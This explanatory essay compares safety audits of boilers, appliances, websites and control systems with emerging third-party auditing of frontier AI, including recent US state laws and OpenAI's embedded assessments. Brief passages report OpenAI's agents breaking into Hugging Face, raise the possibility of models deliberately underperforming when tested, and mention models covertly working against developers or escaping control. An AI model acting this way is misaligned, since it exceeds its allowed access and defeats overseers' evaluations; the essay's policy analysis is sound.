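# Safety Audits in Hardware, Software and Robotics as Models for Auditing Advanced AI

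## What a safety audit is and how the regimes began

A safety audit is a systematic, documented examination of a product, process or organisation against stated criteria. Its purpose is to find hazards before they injure anyone and to give outsiders some reason to trust the findings. Boilers, household appliances, aircraft, computer security products and factory robots all undergo some form of audit, and each industry has developed its own laboratories, inspectors, certificates and supervising bodies. In the 2020s, researchers and legislators began to propose adopting parts of these arrangements for the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them.

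Stated criteria distinguish an audit from an expert's opinion that a machine is safe. An auditor has to name the requirement, show the evidence and say whether the evidence meets the requirement. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) adopts Allford and Carson's definition, in which safety auditors compare what a business does with what it says it does and with what the law requires. A company under audit (the auditee) can follow its own policy and still fail the legal comparison if that policy is lax.

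### A kettle, from standard to factory check

The umbrella term for all this is conformity assessment, which covers testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies: "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A product as simple as an electric kettle can involve all five activities before it goes on sale.

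A safety audit starts with a standard, written by committees of manufacturers, test engineers and other interested parties. For kettles, the international standard is IEC 60335, which has a general part for household appliances and a special part for appliances that heat liquids. It sets limits and describes how to test against them. For example, it covers how much current may leak to the body, how hot the handle may get, and what must happen when somebody switches on an empty kettle.

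The maker then sends a few samples to a laboratory for testing, which means measuring a product's properties by a fixed procedure. Technicians boil the kettle dry, put a high voltage across its insulation and write a report that covers only those samples.

A certification body reads the report and the design file and decides whether to certify. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that the product meets the standard, and it usually comes with permission to print a mark on the base. The laboratory and the certification body often belong to the same firm, but the laboratory reports measurements, while the certification body makes the decision and is responsible for it.

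Next, the certifier's inspector has to visit the factory. Inspection means examining an object or a place, and it relies more on the examiner's judgement than a laboratory test does. The inspector checks that the kettles coming off the line have the same thermostat and plastic as the samples, and that workers test the insulation and earth connection of each one. If the inspector also reviews the records on faulty batches, instrument calibration and changes of supplier, the visit becomes an audit of the factory's processes.

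Accreditation bodies examine the laboratories and certifiers themselves and formally recognise them as competent for specific kinds of work. A laboratory's accreditation to test kettles, for example, does not cover pacemakers.

The same kettle can be assessed from three positions. In first-party assessment, the maker tests its own kettles. In second-party assessment, the buyer does the checking, as when a supermarket chain sends an engineer to the factory before placing a large order. In third-party assessment, the work is done by a laboratory or certifier that neither makes nor buys the kettle. The maker normally pays the laboratory and the certifier, even though they are third parties.

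*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the European system, under which makers of many products, including kettles, may declare conformity themselves and apply the CE mark. They must base the declaration on tests against recognised standards, keep the technical file and accept legal responsibility if the product turns out to be unsafe. High-risk products need third-party assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for this purpose. Public authorities also make spot checks and can order recalls, and retailers and insurers want to see documents too.

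### Products and processes

The laboratory test examines a product, while the factory audit examines an organisation. Mökander makes the same distinction for AI between technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management.

Neither testing samples nor inspecting the factory is enough alone. Tests on three samples can't show whether a kettle made a year later is safe, because the factory may have switched to a cheaper thermostat. A well-run factory can also produce a bad design consistently. Most regimes therefore combine the two, and the balance depends on the product. Kettle audits rely heavily on testing because a technician can provoke most of the dangerous failures on a bench. That isn't true of complex engineered systems. Mökander cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's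 finding that most accidents with such systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than component failure. A component test would not detect those flaws or errors.

Process audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and may make people feel safer than they are. Auditors also depend on the auditee's cooperation for evidence, and Mökander expects intellectual property and privacy law to make evidence harder for AI auditors to get.

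AI auditors have a further reason to examine the company as well as the product. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without ever being sold, because developers use some of their systems only inside the company. If products are tested only at release, such a system would be tested too late, or never tested if it is never released.

### Beginnings

Modern auditing began with finance. Mökander dates it to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Workplace safety audits also go back to industrial Britain, where injuries and deaths were common and trade unions pressed for better conditions. The table lists some early steps in the three fields that AI policy now borrows from, with what prompted each in brackets.

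| Hardware | Software | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| 1866: Hartford Steam Boiler starts to inspect the boilers it insures (insurer, after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded) | 1982: the US aviation body RTCA issues DO-178, on aircraft software (regulator's need to approve it) | 1983: Japan adds robots to its workplace safety rules (accident: a robot killed a worker in 1981) |
| 1894: fire insurers back what becomes Underwriters Laboratories (insurer) | 1983: the US Defense Department publishes the "Orange Book" on computer security (military buyer) | 1986: first US robot safety standard (trade association) |
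| 1926: US Air Commerce Act (legislator, with industry support) | 1998: five governments agree to accept one another's security certificates (government buyers) | 1992: first international robot safety standard (national standards bodies) |

Safety regimes often follow disasters, but the table shows that some had other origins. Brundage and colleagues give the example of American drug approval, which became mandatory only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Aviation leaders, however, championed the 1926 Act because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards, although a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon later helped to raise those standards. None of the software regimes in the table was prompted by deaths. In computer security, a very large customer wanted assurance and could refuse to buy without it.

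### Frontier AI and its outside assessors

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Brundage and colleagues make this exact by including every general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. A system can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because better systems have appeared. The category also spans a wider range of performance, and so includes more systems, when progress is fast than when it is slow.

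Legislators tend to prefer thresholds that a company can calculate in advance, such as revenue, spending or computing power. These are easier to administer, but they can stop reflecting how capable a model is. Early rules counted the computation used in pre-training, which is the first stage of building a language model and was for a long time the largest. Developers have since found large gains in capability from later training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a count of pre-training computation includes neither.

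In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessment of frontier AI with what they thought it should become. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in more of it, but they were critical of current practice. They reported that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and some lasted only days. Evaluators worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts and looked mostly at models, seldom at the companies. The next update to a model could make their findings obsolete. Participation was voluntary, and the field probably had only a few hundred full-time specialists.

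The paper reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information. It states that no such auditing existed yet, but places a few early cases at the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels. Its aims include access comparable to that of trusted internal engineers, adoption by every frontier developer, monitoring that continues after release, and evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on what they find.

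By late November 2026, three American states had legislated on AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, so audits are no longer purely voluntary for the companies it covers. California's two laws direct a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors, and require anyone who offers or conducts an AI audit to be on a state register. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. California's governor also appointed a group of experts to advise on compulsory embedded evaluators and on what counts as an adequate audit, with a report due in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries had backed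 a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

Outside evaluators' access changed too, at least at OpenAI. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after its competitor Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, unreleased models and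 monitoring systems.

This access is far greater than a public interface gives, but less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months. In January, Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's entire staff at 15 to 20. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

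Critics said the terms fell short of what OpenAI had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

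Since the January comparison, access has improved most, though only for a few months and within a scope that OpenAI agreed to. The work at OpenAI still focuses on models, their training and their safeguards, and there is little sign that anyone is examining the company's governance as a whole. Independence has changed least. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored California's auditor register, complained to Jefferson Public Radio. Evaluation methods may also be falling behind, since according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* the systems are developing faster than the means of evaluating them. In that case, more audits would not obviously help. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026),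 from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

### Why people looked to older industries

CSET and CNAS, two Washington think tanks, held five workshop sessions between July and October 2022 on how other fields developed their standards. Speakers covered bank regulation, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. Narayanan and colleagues, who wrote up the sessions, concluded that government agencies need procedures for re-testing AI systems as they change, and that accreditation bodies should ensure that certifiers apply a standard consistently. They also reported that a new rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. At that pace, a rule begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be finished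 between 2032 and 2034.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, began paying researchers for case studies of existing standards. He doubted that anyone could design good standards from first principles, and he hoped to learn of problems that nobody in AI had thought of and solutions that other industries had taken decades to find. He wanted studies of high-stakes regimes with thorough, even adversarial, audits, and of failures such as the rating agencies that misjudged the creditworthiness of bonds. The public list has about forty studies, on subjects from nuclear safeguards to doping controls in boxing. Because he chose cases for their resemblance to AI, and paid by default for no more than 50 hours' work on each, the collection is more useful for learning how a mechanism works than for estimating how often it succeeds.

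The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing for the UK government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, covers medicines, food, finance, transport and energy. *Mission critical* acknowledges that AI has no perfect analogue, and argues that many of the risks depend less on a model's capabilities than on how a particular system functions in the setting where people use it. Brundage and colleagues would instead start with the developer, because an improvement there reaches every product built on the model, though they also want separate assessments in high-risk settings.

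There are good reasons to doubt that any of these regimes can be transferred whole to AI. Food testing has more than a century of research behind it, while the science of AI safety is young. Brundage and colleagues also think that AI systems might deliberately perform worse when tested, which a kettle does not do. But reformers could adopt parts of a regime separately: a numerical target, a development record, a graded certificate, an inspector's right of entry, a rule about who pays, or a duty to report accidents. Each part works in its home industry because certain conditions hold there, such as known hazards, a stable design or a buyer who can refuse to buy. The question is which of these mechanisms carry over to frontier AI, and under what conditions.

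## Insurers, safety marks and legal duties to be audited

Companies rarely agree to an audit unless someone they depend on insists, because audits cost money, take engineers away from other work and may uncover something embarrassing. For steam boiler owners, the demand came first from insurers and, about half a century later, from the state.

### How boiler inspection became law

The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1854, employed mechanical engineers to inspect the boilers of its members, who paid a subscription. The inspections and repairs came with a guarantee, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. Between 1864 and 1874, boiler explosions in Britain killed 617 people and injured 997. The first company formed to insure against explosions opened in 1859, according to Grace's Guide's *Steam Boiler Assurance Co*. Its chief engineer, Robert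 Longridge, had earlier been chief engineer of the Manchester association.

In the United States in the 1850s, a boiler exploded almost every four days. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, recounts in its company history that most people dismissed explosions as acts of God, and that factory owners expected to lose one or two workers. In 1857 some young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a science discussion club, where they often talked about boilers. They devised a scheme combining insurance with inspection. The insurance would give owners a reason to let inspectors in. It would also provide assurance that the inspections were good, because the insurer would have to pay if a boiler blew up. They founded the company in 1866.

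HSB's scheme would work even if the company cared only about profit. An insurer stands to lose its own money if it passes a cracked boiler, and it can refuse to cover an owner who won't make repairs. HSB's history puts safety ahead of profit among the founders' motives, but a company can be expected to describe itself that way.

The inspections may have worked very well. According to Grace's Guide, the Manchester association reported in 1896 that only one of the 44 explosions it had recorded in the past year was in a member's boiler. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of British boilers belonged to members. Careful owners were also probably more willing to join, so members' boilers may have been somewhat safer even before they were inspected.

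Insurers' rules gradually became the industry's rules. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* shows that HSB drew up its "Hartford Standards" for boilers in 1888 and that the American boiler makers' association adopted them a year later. The standards did not bind uninsured owners, and no American state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century. On 10 March 1905, an old boiler in use as a backup during maintenance on a newer one exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts appointed a five-man board, which published boiler laws in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

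Other states wrote their own rules, and each wanted its own stamp on boilers. A campaigner for uniform laws told state inspectors that he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. In 1911 ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, formed a committee to write a single code. Its members included an insurance engineer, two professors, two boiler manufacturers and a steel producer. The 114-page code came out in 1915. State inspectors formed a National Board in 1919 to apply it uniformly, and by 1924 the Board had commissioned 338 inspectors and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of the code by law.

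A legislature that adopts a code in this way makes a private document binding without having to write the engineering rules itself. In this case, it could rely on rules that makers and insurers had tried out for decades. The process took 61 years from the Manchester association to the ASME code, including ten years after the Grover explosion.

### Underwriters Laboratories and its mark

Boiler insurers could send someone to inspect each boiler, but fire insurers couldn't inspect every lamp, switch and socket, so they paid for a laboratory to test designs. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened it in 1894, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. One laboratory could serve every insurer, and one set of tests could cover thousands of identical products, as long as the factory kept making the product UL had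 tested.

UL combines sample tests with factory visits. Its engineers test a sample against a standard, often one that UL published, and record the approved construction, including the critical components and materials. UL's field staff then visit the factory unannounced, typically four times a year, to check that products on the line match this record. If they find an unapproved change, the maker must correct it or remove the UL mark.

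No general federal law requires a toaster to carry a UL mark. Manufacturers want one because many retailers won't stock appliances that no recognised laboratory has listed, and because local inspectors can reject such equipment under electrical codes adopted by cities and states.

The rules are stricter for workplaces, where OSHA requires employers to use certified equipment in many categories, especially electrical ones. Its early rules named only UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory that also has roots in insurance. After a smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, went to court, OSHA created a programme in 1988 that any competent laboratory can apply to join. An applicant must show that it can perform the tests in a given standard, make follow-up checks at factories and handle complaints, and that it is independent of the makers and users of what it tests. OSHA thus acts as an accreditation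 body and leaves product testing to the laboratories.

Frontier AI lacks most of these gatekeepers. No local inspector has to approve a model before people use it, and a developer can distribute an update to every user in an afternoon. A large customer could take the inspector's place. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defence. Military buyers created demand for computer security evaluations in a similar way, but this approach only influences developers that want government contracts.

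### Adverse selection and the online trust seals

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals certifying their privacy practices. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on, to examine roughly half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every web form it found and counted the junk mail each address received. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware.

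| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

So a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

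He attributed the gap to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the people the offerer least wants to deal with, and the offerer can't tell them from the rest. Health insurance has this problem if sick people are the most eager to buy it. A seal is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so if honest and dishonest sites can get one equally easily, the dishonest ones may gain more from applying.

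Edelman put the condition for a useful seal in terms of probability. Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's estimate that the site is trustworthy only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if trustworthy sites get the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. In his data about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

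Edelman suggested that visitors are slow to work this out, so an issuer with respectable early members can keep selling seals on its reputation for years. TRUSTe's membership history fits this. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of a fuller list of 1,554 in January 2006. He had to judge the past members by their later behaviour, though, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

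TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to change something first. Its better defence was that its privacy seal did not restrict junk mail or downloads, the things SiteAdvisor measured. Part of the problem may therefore have been that the public mistook a narrow certificate for a broad one. TRUSTe's own complaint records are harder to explain. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

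BBBOnLine, a competitor, investigated applicants more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 sites in the data, about 1%, were untrustworthy, but that is too few to prove much, and the advantage was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. BBBOnLine was also slow, with a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates issued at the time. It eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

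Boiler owners and website owners both joined voluntarily, but the Manchester association seems to have attracted the careful ones. Its inspectors examined the boilers, and its guarantee meant that a missed defect would cost it money. TRUSTe collected a fee for each site it certified and had little to lose in the short run if the site turned out to be untrustworthy. A voluntary AI certificate could attract either careful or careless developers, because those with problems to hide will avoid a demanding audit but may be the most eager for an easy one.

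### Could insurers do the same for AI?

In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, proposed an audit system for highly automated machines such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The group included researchers from NASA and the reinsurer Swiss Re and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They thought that ethical principles for AI had multiplied without much effect on how engineers work, and offered three that an auditor could check:

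- *Assessment*: before anyone puts a system into use, the developer lists the ways it could do harm and shows how it has reduced them.
- *Audit trail*: the system records what it does, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.
- *Adherence*: the system complies with the rules of the place and industry in which it operates.

An independent auditor would turn these into rules with only two possible answers, "compliant" or "non-compliant". This works for a question such as whether a car keeps a log, but much less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance and the hardest question is how much risk remains after the developer has followed every rule.

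Falco and colleagues named insurers, courts and government agencies as possible enforcers of audits. Insurers could refuse to cover unaudited companies. Courts could treat an audit as part of reasonable care, making an unaudited company more likely to lose a lawsuit after an accident. Agencies could make audits compulsory, though Falco and colleagues preferred to start with incentives such as tax breaks while regulators were still learning about the risks.

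The proposal relies on insurers to create demand for audits, but insurers would first need much of the information that audits would supply, a problem Falco and colleagues partly acknowledged. Insurers need agreed expectations of how a safe system behaves, and few existed for highly automated systems. They also need to know who caused an accident. If a garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre and knocks its sensors out of line, the blame could fall on the garage, the carmaker or the software developer.

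The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in 2025, tries to get around this by developing the standard and the insurance together, much as HSB did. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as answering a company's customer calls. It sets requirements for data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An agent must pass technical tests and an outside audit to be certified, and it is tested again during the year. The certificate can help the agent's maker get insurance. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, announced that it had insured its voice agents on this basis.

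This shows that someone is willing to price the risk of a customer-service agent that promises the wrong refund or leaks an address. Two of AIUC's staff also co-wrote Brundage's paper, which is about much larger risks. It is far from clear that the same model would extend to those risks.

The usual objection is that insurers can't price AI catastrophes because there have been none. Insurers normally set premiums from the frequency and cost of past claims. Without past claims, the premium is a guess, and a cautious insurer would rather exclude the risk. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

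Supporters of insurance reply that boiler insurers started with little data too. No insurer had a claims history in 1859, because none had sold the policy before, so they relied on inspections instead. Longridge used his early reports to his company to draw general lessons about common defects from boilers he had inspected, and in later ones he described particular explosions and their likely causes, according to Elton Engineering Books, a bookseller that has handled the reports. The Manchester association also kept registers of explosions. An insurer could begin with a rough price, turn away the worst boilers and adjust the premium as it learned more.

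I would put more weight on this reply if boilers had exploded less often.

The early boiler insurers lacked claims data, but they could learn from explosions, which happened once every four days, or about 90 times a year. An engineer could examine the wreckage of each. The damage was mostly local, according to ASME's history of the code, so a single explosion was unlikely to ruin an insurer that covered many boilers. A flaw in a widely used AI model, by contrast, could affect all its customers at once.

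Fire insurers' long experience of house fires did not protect them from a very large fire, and the Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them. Insurers later covered nuclear power with almost no reactor accidents to learn from. In 1957 American insurers pooled their resources and offered $60 million of cover per reactor. Congress promised up to $500 million on top and capped the operators' liability at the total.

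Insurers have repeatedly started covering risks without a loss history when the most they could lose was limited, so the lack of one is a smaller obstacle to insuring AI than the size of a possible catastrophe. An insurer with a capped policy will inspect with its own share of the loss in mind. Damage above the cap falls on the state or the victims, who then have reason to want their own audit.

### The CE mark and the AI Act

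European product law makes some form of assessment compulsory, but often lets the maker carry it out. Under the EU's Pressure Equipment Directive, for example, a boiler must withstand the pressures it will meet, and its safety devices must keep the pressure within its limit. These essential requirements describe the result and leave most of the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a boiler made to that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The maker may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

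Next the maker works out the hazard category, which for pressure equipment depends mainly on pressure, size and contents. In the lowest category the maker assesses its own product. In higher categories it must use a notified body, which may examine the design, test the finished equipment or audit the factory's quality system. The maker then prepares the technical file, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark, as for a kettle. Authorities later carry out spot checks, known as market surveillance. Because makers in the lowest category assess their own products, the CE mark alone doesn't show that an outsider has examined anything.

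The EU's AI Act of 2024 copies this structure for high-risk AI systems. Its essential requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It has harmonised standards, technical files, declarations and a CE mark too. The choice of assessor depends on the use:

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
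| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI safety components in products that already need outside assessment, such as lifts | The assessor under the existing product law |

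An AI tool that ranks job applicants thus needs no outside auditor under the Act. The standards bodies have been late with the standards. This matters more than it would for boilers, because the Act's requirements are so general that a provider has little else to measure itself against. The high-risk duties were mostly due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

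This procedure doesn't cover frontier models themselves. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable, and doesn't require them to carry a CE mark. The European procedure is useful for AI mainly as a way to sort products by who should assess them. It would be more reassuring for frontier AI if the rules that providers assess themselves against were as mature as those for pressure vessels.

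### What a legal duty achieves

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, directly requires audits of automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law sets no score that the tool must reach.

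For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can override human judgement. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that are ignoring the law.

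The city's enforcement agency relied heavily on complaints, and candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. New York State's comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas early thresholds counted only pre-training. Covered developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of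 those that have filed, so outsiders will have a good idea of who owes an audit. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, according to Mondaq, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Each large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks by 1 January 2028. The Act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Grover explosion would have passed the casualty threshold, so the range starts with losses that insurers already handle, but it has no upper limit.

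The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

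The Illinois Act confines the audit to its section on frameworks and the reports that go with them, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. The duties to report accidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The framework section lists ten matters that a developer must address but sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it could receive a favourable report. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI still has no equivalent of the boiler code for them to apply.

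Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may first remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the removals as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators seem to have expected the state to sometimes hold them.

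A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, though other laws still allow lawsuits over actual harm. The penalties alone are unlikely to deter a large developer. A published report of serious deviations might, if customers, insurers or courts act on it, but they will have to rely on a version that the developer has edited.

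## Numerical risk targets and what testing can prove

The Illinois Act leaves each AI developer to decide how much risk is too much. Engineers of chemical plants, railways and aircraft often have to meet a numerical target instead, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and an auditor can ask for evidence that the system meets it. This evidence is usually easy to get for a relay or a valve, but for software it becomes much more expensive as the target gets stricter. Some targets are so strict that no practical amount of testing could confirm that software meets them.

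### From a tolerable risk to a target for each part

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, starts from tolerable risk. IEC (2022) defines this as the risk people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without protection, then compare that with the tolerable rate to work out how reliable the protection has to be.

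Suppose a plant without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. In the IEC's example, a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80, meaning that it fails once in every 80 times it is needed, would reduce this to about once in 800 years. Whether 800 years is long enough is a value judgment.

A safety function is a specific protective action, such as opening valve Y within 2 seconds when the pressure in vessel X reaches 2.6 bar. IEC 61508 grades the reliability of these functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that acts only occasionally, like the valve, has a target per demand, while one that works continuously has a target per hour. O'Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, gives the bands:

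| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous) | Probability of failure per demand (occasional) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers can divide the risk reduction among several layers of protection. In its guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm once in 10 times, or once in 100 at best. If an automatic valve that fails once in 100 times backs up a typical operator, both fail once in 1,000 times, provided their failures are independent. HSE also accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, however good the system is supposed to be.

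Aviation uses the same figure as the ceiling for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Large aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth, so the target for all systems together became one in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody could check a design against this until engineers had analysed every system on board. As the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) explains, the regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

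10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours reasonable, though it sounds excessive. They calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

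### Worn parts and wrong designs

Hardware fails at random because parts wear out, corrode or break. An engineer can run a thousand relays for a year, count the failures and calculate a rate. Redundancy greatly reduces that rate. If each of two independent pumps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

Design faults are different because every copy has them. A second computer running the same program gives no protection against a bug, since it will make the same mistake on the same input. These faults are also common. The British regulator studied 34 incidents involving control systems. According to IEC's summary, it traced 44% of the failures to the specification, and more than 60% to mistakes made before the system entered service. The sample is small, but the results fit Leveson's finding about accidents with complex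 systems.

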